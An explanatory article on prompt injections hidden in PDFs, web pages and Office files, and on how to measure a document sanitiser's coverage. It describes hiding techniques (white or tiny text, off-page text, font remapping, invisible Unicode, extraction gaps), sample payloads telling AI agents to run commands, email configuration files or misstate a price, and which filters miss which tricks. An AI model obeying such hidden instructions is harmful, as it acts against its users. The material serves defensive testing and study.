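# Measuring which hidden prompt injections a document filter catches and which it misses

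## Hidden instructions in documents and the filters that look for them

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone other than a language model's user or developer places in content the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. The text that the attacker wants the model to read is called the payload. If the attack works, the model follows the instruction as though it came from the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and traced the weakness to a blurred line between data and instructions. Many applications join the developer's instructions and the outside text into one stretch of natural language. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), these applications have no reliable way to keep the two apart.

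Anyone who looks at a document may notice a payload printed in plain view, but hiding it takes little skill. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page affected Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser even though the user could not see them. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) credits Mark Riedl with identifying the threat in March 2023, when white text on his web page led Bing to give false information about him. The technique has since spread beyond demonstrations. In July 2026, Search Engine Journal reported, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion with a message to AI models scattered through it in white three-point type. The court noticed because the filing had more white space than his earlier ones, and it sanctioned him in August.

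### Two views of one file

The rendered view of a document is the page as a person sees it in a browser, a PDF reader or an Office application. A model usually receives the output of an extractor instead, which is software that converts the file into plain text or something close to it. Developers could give the model pictures of the pages, but *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much for Office documents. The user ordinarily sees only the rendered view, not the text the model receives.

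A PDF viewer and a text extractor interpret the same character codes separately. The page's drawing commands tell the viewer to paint certain codes from a certain font at certain coordinates, and the viewer looks up each code's shape in the font. The extractor needs the letter each code stands for, which it looks up in a different table that a font may include to support search and accessibility tools. If that table is missing, the extractor tries to infer the letter from the font's internal name for the shape. If that fails too, it uses the code itself as the character. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that ISO 32000, the PDF standard, does not require the painted page and the extracted text to agree. They do not consider this a fault in the format, which is older than language models and has good reasons for handling text separately. The problem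 arises when later systems assume that the two match.

Web pages and Office files have the same split for different reasons. A browser applies a stylesheet, the set of rules that decides how a page looks, but a simple extractor may ignore it. A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of many parts, such as speaker notes, document properties and hidden sheets, and extractors differ in which parts they return. Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may also display the same file differently, so text hidden in one may be visible in the other. Li therefore defines the rendered view relative to one application in its default view.

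### Ways of hiding text

A hiding technique puts text in a file so that software reads it but a person looking at the page does not. The most common, according to Murray, is to match the colour of the text to its background. An author can also make text transparent, or shrink it until it looks like a speck or a thin line. Other options are to place the text outside the page area, where the viewer never shows it, or to cover it with an opaque image or shape. In a PDF, the author can also put text in a layer that is switched off. The nearest equivalents are undisplayed blocks on a web page and hidden rows in a spreadsheet.

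Ordinary viewers do not display comments and metadata on the page, so instructions placed there do not need to be disguised. Khodayari and colleagues treat both as invisible by construction and separate them from text hidden by styling.

Invisible Unicode characters can hide instructions without relying on page layout. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of tag characters that mirrors the ordinary Latin letters. Mainstream chat windows and code editors don't display these characters, but a model's tokenizer, which cuts text into units for the model, still reads them. According to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the technique works entirely because of this difference. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes a second scheme, which spells out each letter in binary using two kinds of zero-width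 character. Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program displaying it. For *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), researchers displayed 235 candidate characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. They discarded those with a visible effect but declined to call the rest invisible everywhere.

A font can hide an instruction without making any text invisible. It can draw the shape of one letter for a character code that the extractor's table maps to another letter, so the reader sees a harmless word while the extractor gives the model a different one.

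Techniques that share one root cause form a technique family. For example, text just below the bottom edge of a page and text far to its left both belong to the off-page text family. The number of techniques depends on how finely one divides them. Murray describes nine for PDFs and web pages together, while Liu and Ming, for PDFs alone, list 25 ways the two views can differ.

### Three kinds of defence

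The most direct defence is to look for the techniques used to hide text. A filter is a single rule or detector that targets one hiding technique or family of techniques. It might flag text whose colour matches the background or delete blocks that a stylesheet hides. A document sanitiser is a set of filters that removes or flags suspect content before a document reaches a model. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor for AI systems, has built-in filters of this kind. Because these filters examine how the file displays text, rewording the payload doesn't help an attacker evade them.

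Hidden-text filters miss any payload hidden in a way that their rules don't anticipate, and any document that misleads without hiding text. Li gives the example of a budget spreadsheet in which a cell stores the value 1,000,000 but has a number format, an ordinary Excel feature, that shows figures in thousands. The person approving the budget sees 1,000 dollars, but a widely used extractor returns the stored value, and the model reports a budget of a million. Hidden-text filters also cannot judge what a passage is for, so a hidden column of working figures can trigger the same rule as a payload. The result is a false alarm, in which a filter flags or removes a harmless document or harmless text in it.

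Wording classifiers judge whether a piece of text resembles an attack. One example is PromptGuard, a model trained to recognise prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions). Such a classifier can catch visible payloads as well as hidden ones, whatever the hiding technique, as long as the extractor returns the payload in readable form. But it usually runs after extraction. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) stress in *CrackedPDFs* that by then the text's coordinates, the font evidence, and the setting that told the viewer whether to paint the text are gone. In their view, a hidden payload is often suspicious because of how it reached the model, which the words alone do not show.

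A wording classifier therefore cannot tell a hidden instruction from a visible one. Murray's paper prints several real payloads in plain sight as examples, and a working classifier would flag them. It would flag a computer security manual for the same reason. The classifier can also make the opposite error and miss a hidden payload that contains no command. Search Engine Journal describes a study of nearly 200,000 résumés in which more than nine in ten of the hidden injections gave no explicit instruction; they were blocks of keywords meant to influence the model's judgement of the candidate. By the definition at the start of this section these are hardly injections, but an employer would want to know about them, and a rule against white text would find many that a search for commands would miss. Some products therefore run both defences. PixieBrix's *Rules reference*, the documentation of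 a tool that cleans up web pages, lists one rule for known injection wording and another that strips hidden text.

The remaining approach compares the extracted text with the rendered page. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known injections. It then makes an image of the smallest region of the page containing each suspicious passage and runs optical character recognition (OCR) on it. Words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR result count as hidden, and if they overlap with the suspicious wording, the tool reports a hidden prompt. This method doesn't need separate rules for white text, tiny text and other hiding techniques, because they all produce the same mismatch. Like the classifier, PhantomLint can miss payloads that don't sound like instructions, because it runs OCR only on passages that already look suspicious.

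OCR can misread very small print or unfamiliar alphabets, making harmless text appear hidden. It can also make hidden text appear visible. Murray found that the OCR software read near-white letters on white that a person would miss, and had PhantomLint blur low-contrast regions to compensate.

Other gaps come from what the comparison measures. A test for extracted words that are absent from the page does not detect visible words that the extractor dropped or put in the wrong order. Liu and Ming built a font with which the page shows ABC and some extractors return CAB. They argue that no check based on differences could detect this, because the characters are the same. That seems too strong, since a check that compared order would detect it, but such a check would also raise frequent false alarms on tables and multi-column pages, where extractors often scramble the order even without an attack.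 An instruction in plain view passes any such comparison, because it appears both on the page and in the extracted text.

The comparison also has to use the same extractor as the application. Murray found that ChatGPT could read text placed outside a PDF's outermost page boundary, but pdftotext, a common extraction tool, ignores that text, so a check built on pdftotext would have missed it.

A service can also give the model only images of the pages instead of extracted text. Text that leaves no trace in the images then cannot reach the model directly. Instructions printed on the page still can, and *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) examines which parts of a model's answer an outside author can control through them. The protection also ends if the service stops using images. Liu and Ming tested a chat product that appeared to read page images for short PDFs and extracted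 text for a long one, without telling the user.

### A page with six instructions

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test from September 2026. Saxton put up a fake council web page about bin collections and asked a home-built system of AI agents about the service. For human readers, the page listed collection days and a subscription price of £52 a year. It also contained six instructions for AI readers, including ones to run a command, email configuration files to an outside address and tell the user that the subscription was free. Saxton calls all six hidden, although one was a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

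| Where the instruction was | Visible on the page? | Reached the model? |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No |
| Text description of an image | No | No |
| Block that the stylesheet does not display | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes |
| One-pixel element | No | Yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

No hidden-text filter was used here. The extractor kept the page's text nodes, which are the stretches of text between its tags, and ignored the stylesheet, so it kept white text and text in undisplayed blocks. It dropped the comment and the image description with the rest of the markup because they are not text nodes. The other four instructions appeared in the extracted text as ordinary text, just like the collection days.

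None of the four instructions did any harm. Saxton asked the question by three routes, one of them an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the right price, listed the instructions as untrusted text and did not follow them. Saxton does not rely on this, since the next page will be worded differently, and has separate controls that stop an agent from writing or sending anything once it has read a web page. The relevant event for judging a sanitiser is an exposure, which occurs when hidden or altered text reaches the extractor's output or the model, whatever the model then does with it. Saxton's page produced three exposures and also contained a visible note, which hidden-text filters are not meant to stop.

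Now suppose someone adds a sanitiser with two filters, one for undisplayed blocks and one for text that matches its background. It catches two of the instructions and misses the one-pixel element. The extractor still removes the comment and the image description, as it did without any filter. A vendor could correctly say that the sanitiser caught two of the five hidden instructions, or two of the three that would otherwise have got through. Someone who looked only at the final text would also be correct to count four of the five as stopped.

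Coverage is the share of a stated list of hiding techniques that a sanitiser catches under stated conditions. The bin page shows why both the list and the conditions must be stated. Whether the visible note counts depends on the list. The conditions include the extractor and how the tester checks what came through. With only six instructions, Saxton could read the agents' replies. Larger tests usually use a canary, a harmless unique string placed in a test file to show whether content at that spot reaches the output. A missing canary is weak evidence of a catch by itself, because the canary is also missing when the extractor crashes on the file. A test in which the extractor fails or returns nothing is called a dropout, and it counts as neither a catch nor a miss.

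The two instructions that vanished from Saxton's page, one in a comment and one in an image description, need the most care. Some applications give the model the raw source of a web page, comments included. In such an application, both instructions would have reached the model, and the imaginary sanitiser would have missed two more injections with the same filters.

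## Where the lists of hiding techniques come from

Coverage is the share of listed techniques that a sanitiser catches, so a figure of 90% means little without knowing which techniques are on the list and how they were chosen. Researchers have built these lists in three ways. Some collect tricks that people have already used or published. Others choose a few independent settings, such as where the text sits and how the viewer draws it, and generate the combinations. Liu and Ming used a third method, searching the PDF specification for places where the page and the extracted text can differ. Each method leaves out different techniques, so the same sanitiser can score differently on different lists.

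### Collecting known tricks

Murray collected nine methods of hiding text in PDFs and web pages. The collection includes white text because job applicants and preprint authors had used it, and malicious fonts because other researchers had recently published the idea. Five more are the familiar methods of making text undisplayed, tiny, covered, off-page or transparent. The last two are a web style that makes text invisible but leaves its space on the page, and clipping text to a region with no area. A viewer paints only the part of clipped text that falls inside the region, so in this case it paints nothing.

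An advantage of a collected list is that most of its tricks have actually been tried. But a trick can join the list only after someone notices or announces it, so the list will lack any technique that has escaped notice so far. Murray did not aim for a complete list. He wrote that there are "myriad ways" to hide text and that attackers have a motive to keep finding more, and he used the nine techniques to argue that a detector should not depend on which technique is used.

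Collections also reflect what the collector wanted to test. Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, cover Word files as well as PDFs and web pages. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that retrieve web content before answering, concentrates on off-screen text, image descriptions, labels for screen readers, and zero-width or look-alike characters, with only a small share of PDF and SVG files. It favours carriers whose text typically reaches the model. That is sensible for testing attacks that have a chance of working, but it means the list depends on an assumption about what the extractor keeps. The extractor used on Saxton's bin-collection page dropped the instruction in an image description with the rest of the markup.

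### Crossing independent settings

Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated the hidden text in their benchmark, CrackedPDFs, by combining three choices. The text could be off the page, near the margin or inside the page. It could be unpainted, tiny, white or low in contrast. The program that inserted it could add a new stream, which is a sequence of drawing commands, or modify an existing one. These options give 24 combinations, and ordinary visible print placed off the page adds two more. Visible print near the margin or inside the page would reveal the attack, so a compatibility filter removed or altered those combinations. The remaining combinations have nearly equal numbers of files.

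This method covers combinations that a collector might not think of. For example, it could reveal that a filter finds white text in its own stream but misses it in a stream that also draws the visible page. The method also produces a lot of repetition. White text off the page is hidden in two ways, and a filter aimed at either property should catch it. A filter for off-page text alone would catch 10 of the 26 combinations above, or 38%, although it addresses only one of the five reasons the text is invisible.

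Crossing can only combine settings that are already on its axes. The settings listed here don't generate text in a switched-off layer, text under an image, or text whose font displays different characters from those stored in the file. The benchmark includes some attack families that go beyond simple placement and painting, such as acrostics, but unseen hiding methods are outside its stated scope.

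A grid can also suggest techniques that nobody has described. Thienpreecha and Subramanian sketch the wider threat as a 16-cell grid that crosses four layers of a document system with four degrees or means of concealment. Some cells contain a recognisable trick, such as white text. Others, such as "layout-level encoded payload", do little more than repeat the names of their row and column. A cell with no recognisable trick may be a good place to look for a new attack, or there may be none to find.

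In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) classify payloads by both location and concealment method. They consider a suspect who plants text on a device, expecting investigators to examine it with a language model. They also ask who cannot see the text, which most lists leave implicit. White text on a white page is hidden from an investigator who opens the PDF in a viewer, but visible to one who reads the text extracted by Autopsy, a forensic program. If the text is saved as a picture, a person can read it but a text-only model never receives it.

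For each pair of hiding place and concealment method, Breitinger and colleagues record separately whether the payload is visible to software tools, the human examiner and the model. They stress that their table describes one particular set of tools, and that adding OCR or metadata extraction would change the entries. They also call both places and concealment methods "open sets", so the table has no fixed number of rows or columns and no natural total for calculating coverage.

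### Searching the specification

Liu and Ming started from the rules of the format rather than from attacks. Earlier work had already used disagreement between parsers, the programs that interpret a file's structure, to find PDFs that broke the standard. *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers* (2020) describes an experiment that ran files through a large collection of parsers. Many of them shared no code, so they might interpret an ambiguous passage in the standard differently. Liu and Ming were instead looking for files that look right on the page but give a model different text.

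The PDF standard is written in prose, so Liu and Ming worked from the Arlington PDF Model, which lists the format's objects, fields, permitted values and constraints in machine-readable tables. They used a language model to search the tables for points where reasonable programs might behave differently, such as when a field is missing and each program has its own fallback. They instructed the model to quote the exact table cell behind every proposal and not to invent rules. They treated the proposals only as hypotheses and discarded any that could not affect the page's appearance or the extracted text.

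Liu and Ming then built small PDFs around the remaining candidates, producing 532 test groups that each contained several variants of one suspected difference. They ran the variants through a panel of open-source PDF engines and compared the page images and the extracted text, ignoring differences in white space. In 154 groups, at least two engines produced different results. The text differed in 72 of these. The other 82 differed only in how the page looked, which does not change the text that a model receives.

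Different alterations to a file can cause the same behaviour in an extractor, so Liu and Ming merged those of the 72 groups that had the same extracted output and the same underlying mechanism. They then made one file with a canary for each remaining mechanism. A file could enter the catalogue only if its page had a stable visible meaning, an extractor returned some text that differed from the page, and one dominant mechanism explained the difference. Twenty-five mechanisms met these conditions, and Liu and Ming call them extraction gaps.

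Comparing engines is an imperfect way to find such gaps. If every engine paints nothing and extracts the payload, the page and the text differ completely, but the engines all give the same results, so the group drops out. Yet three of the final 25 gaps appeared in all ten of the tested programs that can both display a PDF and extract its text. The comparison was evidently less strict than this rule implies, perhaps because a difference in one variant was enough to keep a whole group.

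The catalogue's entry conditions exclude other hiding techniques. An extractor must return some text, which rules out tricks that make a visible passage disappear from the extraction. One mechanism must dominate, which rules out the layered combinations that crossing readily produces. The search did not cover instructions in metadata or invisible Unicode characters, and any point the language model did not propose went untested. Liu and Ming describe the catalogue as "not complete coverage over PDF parser behavior".

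### The four families of PDF gaps

Liu and Ming sort the 25 gaps by root cause. Three are semantic overrides, in which the file gives a passage replacement text that differs from the text on the page. Document authors can add replacement text to help screen readers and to make copying work properly. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows the word SAFE, but an extractor that uses the replacement text returns FRAUD.

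Eleven gaps involve hidden text. Most are on Murray's list, but one uses the outlines of letters as a stencil for later drawing and never paints the letters. An extractor that reads the text commands without tracking how the viewer uses them will still return the words.

Three gaps concern reading order. A PDF places each piece of text by coordinates and does not have to store the pieces in reading order. Suppose a page shows six words in two columns, which a person reads across the rows as A B, C D and E F. If the file stores the left column first, some extractors return A C E B D F. If the left column contains names and the right column amounts, the model may then attach an amount to the wrong name.

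The remaining eight gaps arise in font decoding, where an extractor works out which letters a font's codes represent. One gap involves composite fonts, a type of PDF font with several linked parts. When one of the fields describing the font is missing, the page still looks right, but some extractors read the stored bytes in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead of the Latin letters on the page.

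| Family | Gaps | Without an earlier counterpart, according to Liu and Ming | Is there hidden text to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | 2 | No |
| Hidden text | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| Reading order | 3 | 2 | No |
| Font decoding | 8 | 6 | No |
| Total | 25 | 14 | In 11 gaps |

With an override, a changed order or a font-decoding gap, the page shows all the text, so a hidden-text filter has nothing to remove. Deleting the affected passage anyway would remove text that the reader can see and the model should receive. A sanitiser would need a different kind of repair, such as ignoring replacement text, rebuilding the reading order from the coordinates, or recovering the letters from an image of the page.

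Some of the 25 gaps may not belong on a list of prompt-injection techniques. An attacker can put any sentence into an override or hidden text, and Liu and Ming call the gaps in these two families payload-carrying. Reordering only rearranges words already on the page, and several font-decoding gaps return garbled characters whose form depends on the extractor. Such errors can easily corrupt an answer, which is what Liu and Ming set out to study, and their test files contain false claims instead of commands. But a string of accidental Chinese characters is unlikely to instruct a model to do anything. Someone measuring protection against injected instructions could reasonably leave those gaps out if they say so when reporting the result.

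### Gaps missing from earlier lists

Liu and Ming compared their catalogue with seven earlier works on PDFs and related attacks. These include the paper by Castagnaro and colleagues and one by Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026), who use features that comply with the PDF standard to make the parsed text differ from the page. Liu and Ming counted an earlier attack as a direct counterpart to a gap if it used the same route through the PDF or a closely related construction at the same point in the chain of interpretation. Having the same goal was not enough. They found no direct counterpart for 14 of the 25 gaps.

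The likely reason is that an attacker needs only one technique that works. White text worked, so few people had reason to ask what an extractor does when a font description is incomplete. Six of the 14 techniques remove a single field from a composite font. Two use replacement text, and two store a page of columns in an unexpected order. The last four do hide text, by clipping it away, using it as a stencil, reducing its height to zero or squeezing it sideways until nobody can read it.

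The count of fourteen is probably one too high, because Murray's paper, which is not among the seven works, lists zero-area clipping as a way to hide text in PDFs. Murray also built a test file for it. Liu and Ming's version puts the payload outside the clipping region instead of shrinking the region to nothing, but that difference seems too small to count as a new mechanism under their own rule. Filters may also already detect a mechanism that is new to the attack literature. Liu and Ming note that the scanner in PDF-Prompt-Injection-Toolkit, an existing open-source kit, already flags clipped text and text of zero height.

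The additions still make a large difference to a score. Eight of Murray's nine methods apply to PDFs, and a sanitiser that removed all hidden text and did nothing else would catch all eight. It would catch even the malicious font, because the one Murray built for his tests draws every character as a blank. On Liu and Ming's catalogue, the same sanitiser would catch 11 of 25, or 44%. The 100% score on Murray's list would be accurate, but a buyer could not use it to judge how the sanitiser handles overrides, reading order or most font-decoding problems, because the list contains no examples of them.

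A tester also cannot replace an old list with a longer one and assume that it covers the same techniques. The open-source toolkit generates seven sample files, and two of them use metadata and zero-width characters, which are not among the 25 gaps on Liu and Ming's list. A sanitiser that handled both would score no higher on that list.

### Nine methods or 25

Part of the difference between nine methods and 25 gaps comes from how finely each list divides similar tricks. Murray counts text in a switched-off layer and text that the viewer leaves unpainted as two versions of one method, while Liu and Ming list them separately. Liu and Ming also have separate entries for text of almost no size, text of zero height and text squeezed sideways, all of which Murray might have called tiny text. Murray divides off-page text more finely, with one PDF test file that puts the text outside the area viewers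 normally show and another that puts it outside the page's outermost boundary. Liu and Ming have a single entry for off-page text.

Sorting the 25 gaps into categories as broad as Murray's reduces them to ten, if each of the three families other than hidden text counts as one method. The eleven hidden-text gaps fit into seven of his methods, with the stencil trick counted as unpainted text. The imaginary sanitiser that removes all hidden text then catches seven of ten, or 70%, instead of 11 of 25, or 44%, even though the sanitiser and the tricks are the same.

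Castagnaro and colleagues propose a taxonomy of nine poisoning attacks and test with a toolkit of 19 injection techniques, so anyone reporting a coverage figure based on their work would have to state whether it is out of the nine attacks or the 19 techniques.

Broad categories can also conceal failures. Two sanitisers could both be said to handle tiny text when one stops every version of it and the other stops only the easiest. In Liu and Ming's tests, OpenDataLoader's built-in filters suppressed text of almost no size and text of zero height but let through text squeezed sideways. They also suppressed a switched-off layer but let through unpainted text. If a list had one entry for tiny text and one for undisplayed content, a tester would have to record a catch or a miss for each, and either result would be wrong for some of the files. It therefore makes sense to list two techniques separately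 whenever a filter could plausibly catch one and miss the other.

Liu and Ming made some of their divisions to help identify which extractor a service uses from the way it garbles a file. A more complicated file gives more clues, so their catalogue includes two-column and three-column versions of the same reading-order trick, and three-letter and four-letter versions of one font trick. These variants are useful as separate probes, but a coverage figure that counts them separately gives each one as much weight as white text.

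## How test results become a coverage figure

After choosing a list of hiding techniques to test, the tester can record the results in a matrix with a row for each technique and a column for each file format. For each cell, the tester makes a file in that format, hides a canary in it using that technique, runs the file through the sanitiser and the extractor, and notes what comes out.

### The results matrix

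Each cell has one of four outcomes: catch, miss, dropout or not applicable. The sanitiser catches the hidden text if it removes or flags it, and misses it if the text reaches the output without a flag. A dropout counts as neither a catch nor a miss. A cell is not applicable if the format cannot carry the technique. For example, a plain text file has no colours, so it cannot contain white text.

Plain coverage, C, is the number of catches divided by the number of applicable cells:

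C = caught / applicable = caught / (caught + missed + dropout)

Dropouts stay in the denominator, so C is the share of applicable cells in which the tester saw a catch. The remaining share may include dropouts as well as misses, so it is not the miss rate, and a report should give the number of dropouts separately.

A tester also has to run every file with the filters off. If the canary is still missing, the extractor dropped it and the filter had nothing to catch, as with the comment on Saxton's bin-collection page. It seems best to mark that cell "not applicable" for that extractor.

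Liu and Ming ran their 25 PDF gaps through 16 programs and marked each gap-program pair as exposed, clean or dropout. They were measuring extraction, so a clean result does not necessarily mean that a filter caught something. OpenDataLoader, the extractor with built-in hidden-text filters, exposed 11 of the 25 gaps. The other 14, or 56%, did not get through, but only three of them involved hidden text. Two more relied on replacement text, which none of the six text-extraction pipelines in the study returned, probably because they ignore it. At least one of the font files produced no text. On the 11 hidden-text gaps, which its filters are meant to stop, OpenDataLoader's coverage was 3/11, or 27%.

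Dropouts can raise a score in the same way. LM Studio, a desktop application for running models locally, exposed 17 of the gaps, did not expose five, and timed out on three. The clean share is 5/25, or 20%, but counting the timeouts as safe raises it to 8/25, or 32%. Liu and Ming treat dropouts as availability failures. If a file never loads, its payload doesn't reach the model, but the user can't use the document either, and the next version of the software may load the file.

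### One set of results, several figures

The table below is a made-up example and does not describe any real product. It shows ten techniques in four families, tested in PDFs and web pages. The last column gives an invented figure for the share of real attacks that use each technique.

| Family | Technique | PDF | Web page | Assumed share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | White text on white | Caught | Missed | 0.50 |
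| Colour | Near-white text on white | Caught | Missed | 0.10 |
| Colour | Text matching a tinted panel | Caught | Missed | 0.05 |
| Colour | Transparent text | Caught | Caught | 0.05 |
| Size | Text of zero size | Caught | Caught | 0.10 |
| Size | Text one pixel high | Missed | Missed | 0.10 |
| Position | Text outside the page | Missed | Missed | 0.04 |
| Position | Text behind an image | Missed | Missed | 0.03 |
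| Position | Text in a switched-off layer | Dropout | Not applicable | 0.02 |
| Font | Font that maps letters to other letters | Dropout | Missed | 0.01 |

In the PDF column the sanitiser catches five techniques, misses three and drops out on two. Plain coverage is therefore 50%.

Coverage by family uses the same formula, but only on the rows of one family. The sanitiser catches all four colour techniques (100%), one of two size techniques (50%), none of the three position techniques (0%) and misses the only font technique (0%). The average of those four percentages is 38%, which is lower than plain coverage because the sanitiser does best in the family with the most rows.

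Weighted coverage lets some techniques count for more than others:

C_w = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, where the weights w add up to 1

Here c is 1 if the filter catches a technique and 0 otherwise. Each technique is weighted by its assumed share of attacks. The four colour techniques contribute 0.70 and zero-size text contributes 0.10, so weighted coverage is 80%.

| Way of counting the PDF column | Calculation | Figure |
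|---|---|---|
| Average of the four families | (100 + 50 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 38% |
| Plain coverage | 5 / 10 | 50% |
| Dropouts left out | 5 / 8 | 63% |
| Dropouts counted as catches | 7 / 10 | 70% |
| Weighted by assumed share of attacks | 0.70 + 0.10 | 80% |

All of these figures depend on weights. Plain coverage weights every technique at 1/10. The family average weights the only font technique at 1/4 and each colour technique at 1/16, which is hard to defend unless the font family matters that much. Since the sanitiser catches some techniques and misses others, a vendor who chose the weights after seeing the results could produce any figure from 0 to 100%. The weights therefore need to be public and fixed in advance.

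Which figure to use depends on the decision. A developer choosing the next filter to write should look at the separate family scores, which clearly show the zero for position. Someone asking how many of last year's attacks the sanitiser would have stopped needs to weight those scores by counts of real attacks. Those weights go out of date as attackers change techniques, and an adaptive attacker will use a technique the sanitiser misses, however rare it used to be.

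With the second column, for web pages, the coverage figure also depends on how the two formats are combined. The sanitiser catches two of the nine techniques that apply to web pages, or 22%, and seven of the 19 cells across both formats, or 37%. It catches five of the ten techniques in at least one format, but only two in every format where they apply. A vendor whose product sheet has one row per technique and doesn't mention formats could report either five or two.

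### Variants and thresholds

So far each cell has held one result, but a technique such as tiny text has many settings, and a filter may catch some and miss others. *The Invisible Attack*, a blog post about the web-page sanitiser in the AI agent framework OpenClaw, reports that the sanitiser removed text of size zero but passed text one pixel high, and removed transparent text but passed white text on a white background. A tester who tried only the zero-size file would have recorded tiny text as caught.

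One remedy is to test several variants of a technique and calculate the fraction caught, which is the recall within that technique. This fraction can replace the 0 or 1 in the weighted formula, but it depends heavily on which variants the tester picks. Suppose a filter removes text up to one point high, and readers cannot make out anything below three points. A tester who tries sizes of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 points gets a recall of 80%, while another who tries 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points gets 25% from the same filter.

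The threshold does not have this problem. A tester can raise the size in small steps and report where the filter stops catching the text, in this case at a font size of one point. The result shows that text between one and three points high would reach the model without the reader seeing it. Two testers who used different steps can also compare their results. The size should be measured on the page, after any scaling, because the nominal font size in a file may be quite different.

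The largest text size that counts as hidden is a matter of judgement. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet*, an article on hidden content in PDFs, points out that there is no clean cut-off, because the same sentence goes from invisible to tiny to just about readable as the letters grow. A tester therefore has to set the limit, perhaps by asking people to read the page at normal zoom. Some software also lets the customer change the filter's threshold. For example, OneOffTech mentions LiteParse, a parser with a setting for the smallest font size it keeps. A coverage figure for such a tool applies only to the setting used in the test.

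Colour needs more care because visibility depends on both the text colour and the background colour. *The Invisible Attack* suggests flagging text that is three pixels high or smaller, and text whose red, green and blue values are all at least 240 out of 255. The colour rule would catch near-white text on a white page, but it would also flag an ordinary white heading on a dark banner. It would miss grey text on the same grey, for which the post proposes a separate comparison of text and background. A buyer would therefore learn more from tests across a range of contrasts between the two colours than from tests that vary only the text colour.

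The length and position of a payload can also affect whether a filter catches it. Liu and Ming found that the file-reading service for the model Kimi K2.6 removed most standalone hidden paragraphs, but most of the same hiding techniques still worked when they placed a few hidden characters beside visible text on the same line. A test set of only whole paragraphs would not have revealed this weakness.

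Some results fall between a full catch and a full miss. OneOffTech ran one PDF with examples of every technique it described through a range of parsers and scored several of them as partial, mostly for invisible or look-alike characters. Liu and Ming made a file whose page showed the code LARK-27, followed by the hidden characters XQ9, and read it with seven PDF loaders from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Four loaders returned LARK-27XQ9 and one returned only the visible code. Docling put the hidden characters first, and Unstructured returned LARK-27X. A tester who searched the output for LARK-27XQ9 would wrongly clear Docling and Unstructured, and searching for XQ9 alone would still clear Unstructured. Testers therefore have to decide whether one surviving character counts as a miss. One character hardly matters in a payload of several sentences, but it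 could change the answer in a price or a review code.

### How much a small number of tests can show

A perfect score on a few files is weaker evidence than it looks. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are compatible with the results. A 95% interval comes from a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated random samples. The simplest textbook method breaks down at a perfect score, where it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this. For k catches in n tests, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its limits are:

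[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the sanitiser succeeds in all n tests, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). One catch in one test gives a lower limit of 1/4.84, so the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 100%. Ten out of ten gives 72% to 100%. A perfect score on 26 files, the number Murray used to test PhantomLint, gives 87% to 100%.

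The rule of three is a quicker way to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives a limit of roughly 3/n. After 26 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 12%. The Wilson interval gives a limit of 13%, mainly because it splits the 5% between its two ends, while the rule of three puts all of it at one end. To show a failure rate below 1%, a tester would need about 300 tests without a failure. The approximation is poor for very small n, and with one test it gives a limit of 300%.

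Both calculations assume that the test files are a random sample from some population and that the results are independent. Test sets for sanitisers meet neither condition. The tester chooses the techniques, often because they are well known or easy to build, and makes the files from a few templates. If the filter can handle a template, it will catch every file made from it. If a filter caught all of a thousand white-text files from one generator, the interval would be 99.6% to 100%, but it would apply only to white text from that generator, not to white text that attackers produce in other ways.

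Testers can also easily add an uncertainty interval to a coverage figure that does not need one. A sanitiser with fixed rules gives the same result each time it reads the same file with the same settings, so a tester who has run one agreed file for each of ten techniques knows the coverage of those ten files exactly, and repeating the run adds nothing. The figure becomes uncertain when the tester generalises to other variants, other documents or techniques outside the list. An interval would cover that uncertainty only if the ten files were a random sample of the wider group.

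Repeating a test helps when the system's output varies, as a language model's does. When Liu and Ming tested complete services, they made ten separate calls for each gap and form of attack, and counted the gap as exposed if the attack succeeded at least once. That standard is strict for a defender, but requiring at least eight successes would have changed little. In the summary tests, 65 of 69 exposed pairs of gap and service would still have qualified, as would 96 of 100 in the question-answering tests. Liu and Ming give the Wilson interval for eight successes out of ten as 49% to 94%, and say that their scores measure repeatability, not the precise chance of success on one call.

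### What "covered" meant in endpoint security

Security teams have used this kind of score for longer. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against computer systems. Many teams display the catalogue as a grid and colour a technique green once they have a rule to detect it. In one 2020 survey of security professionals, 57% said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

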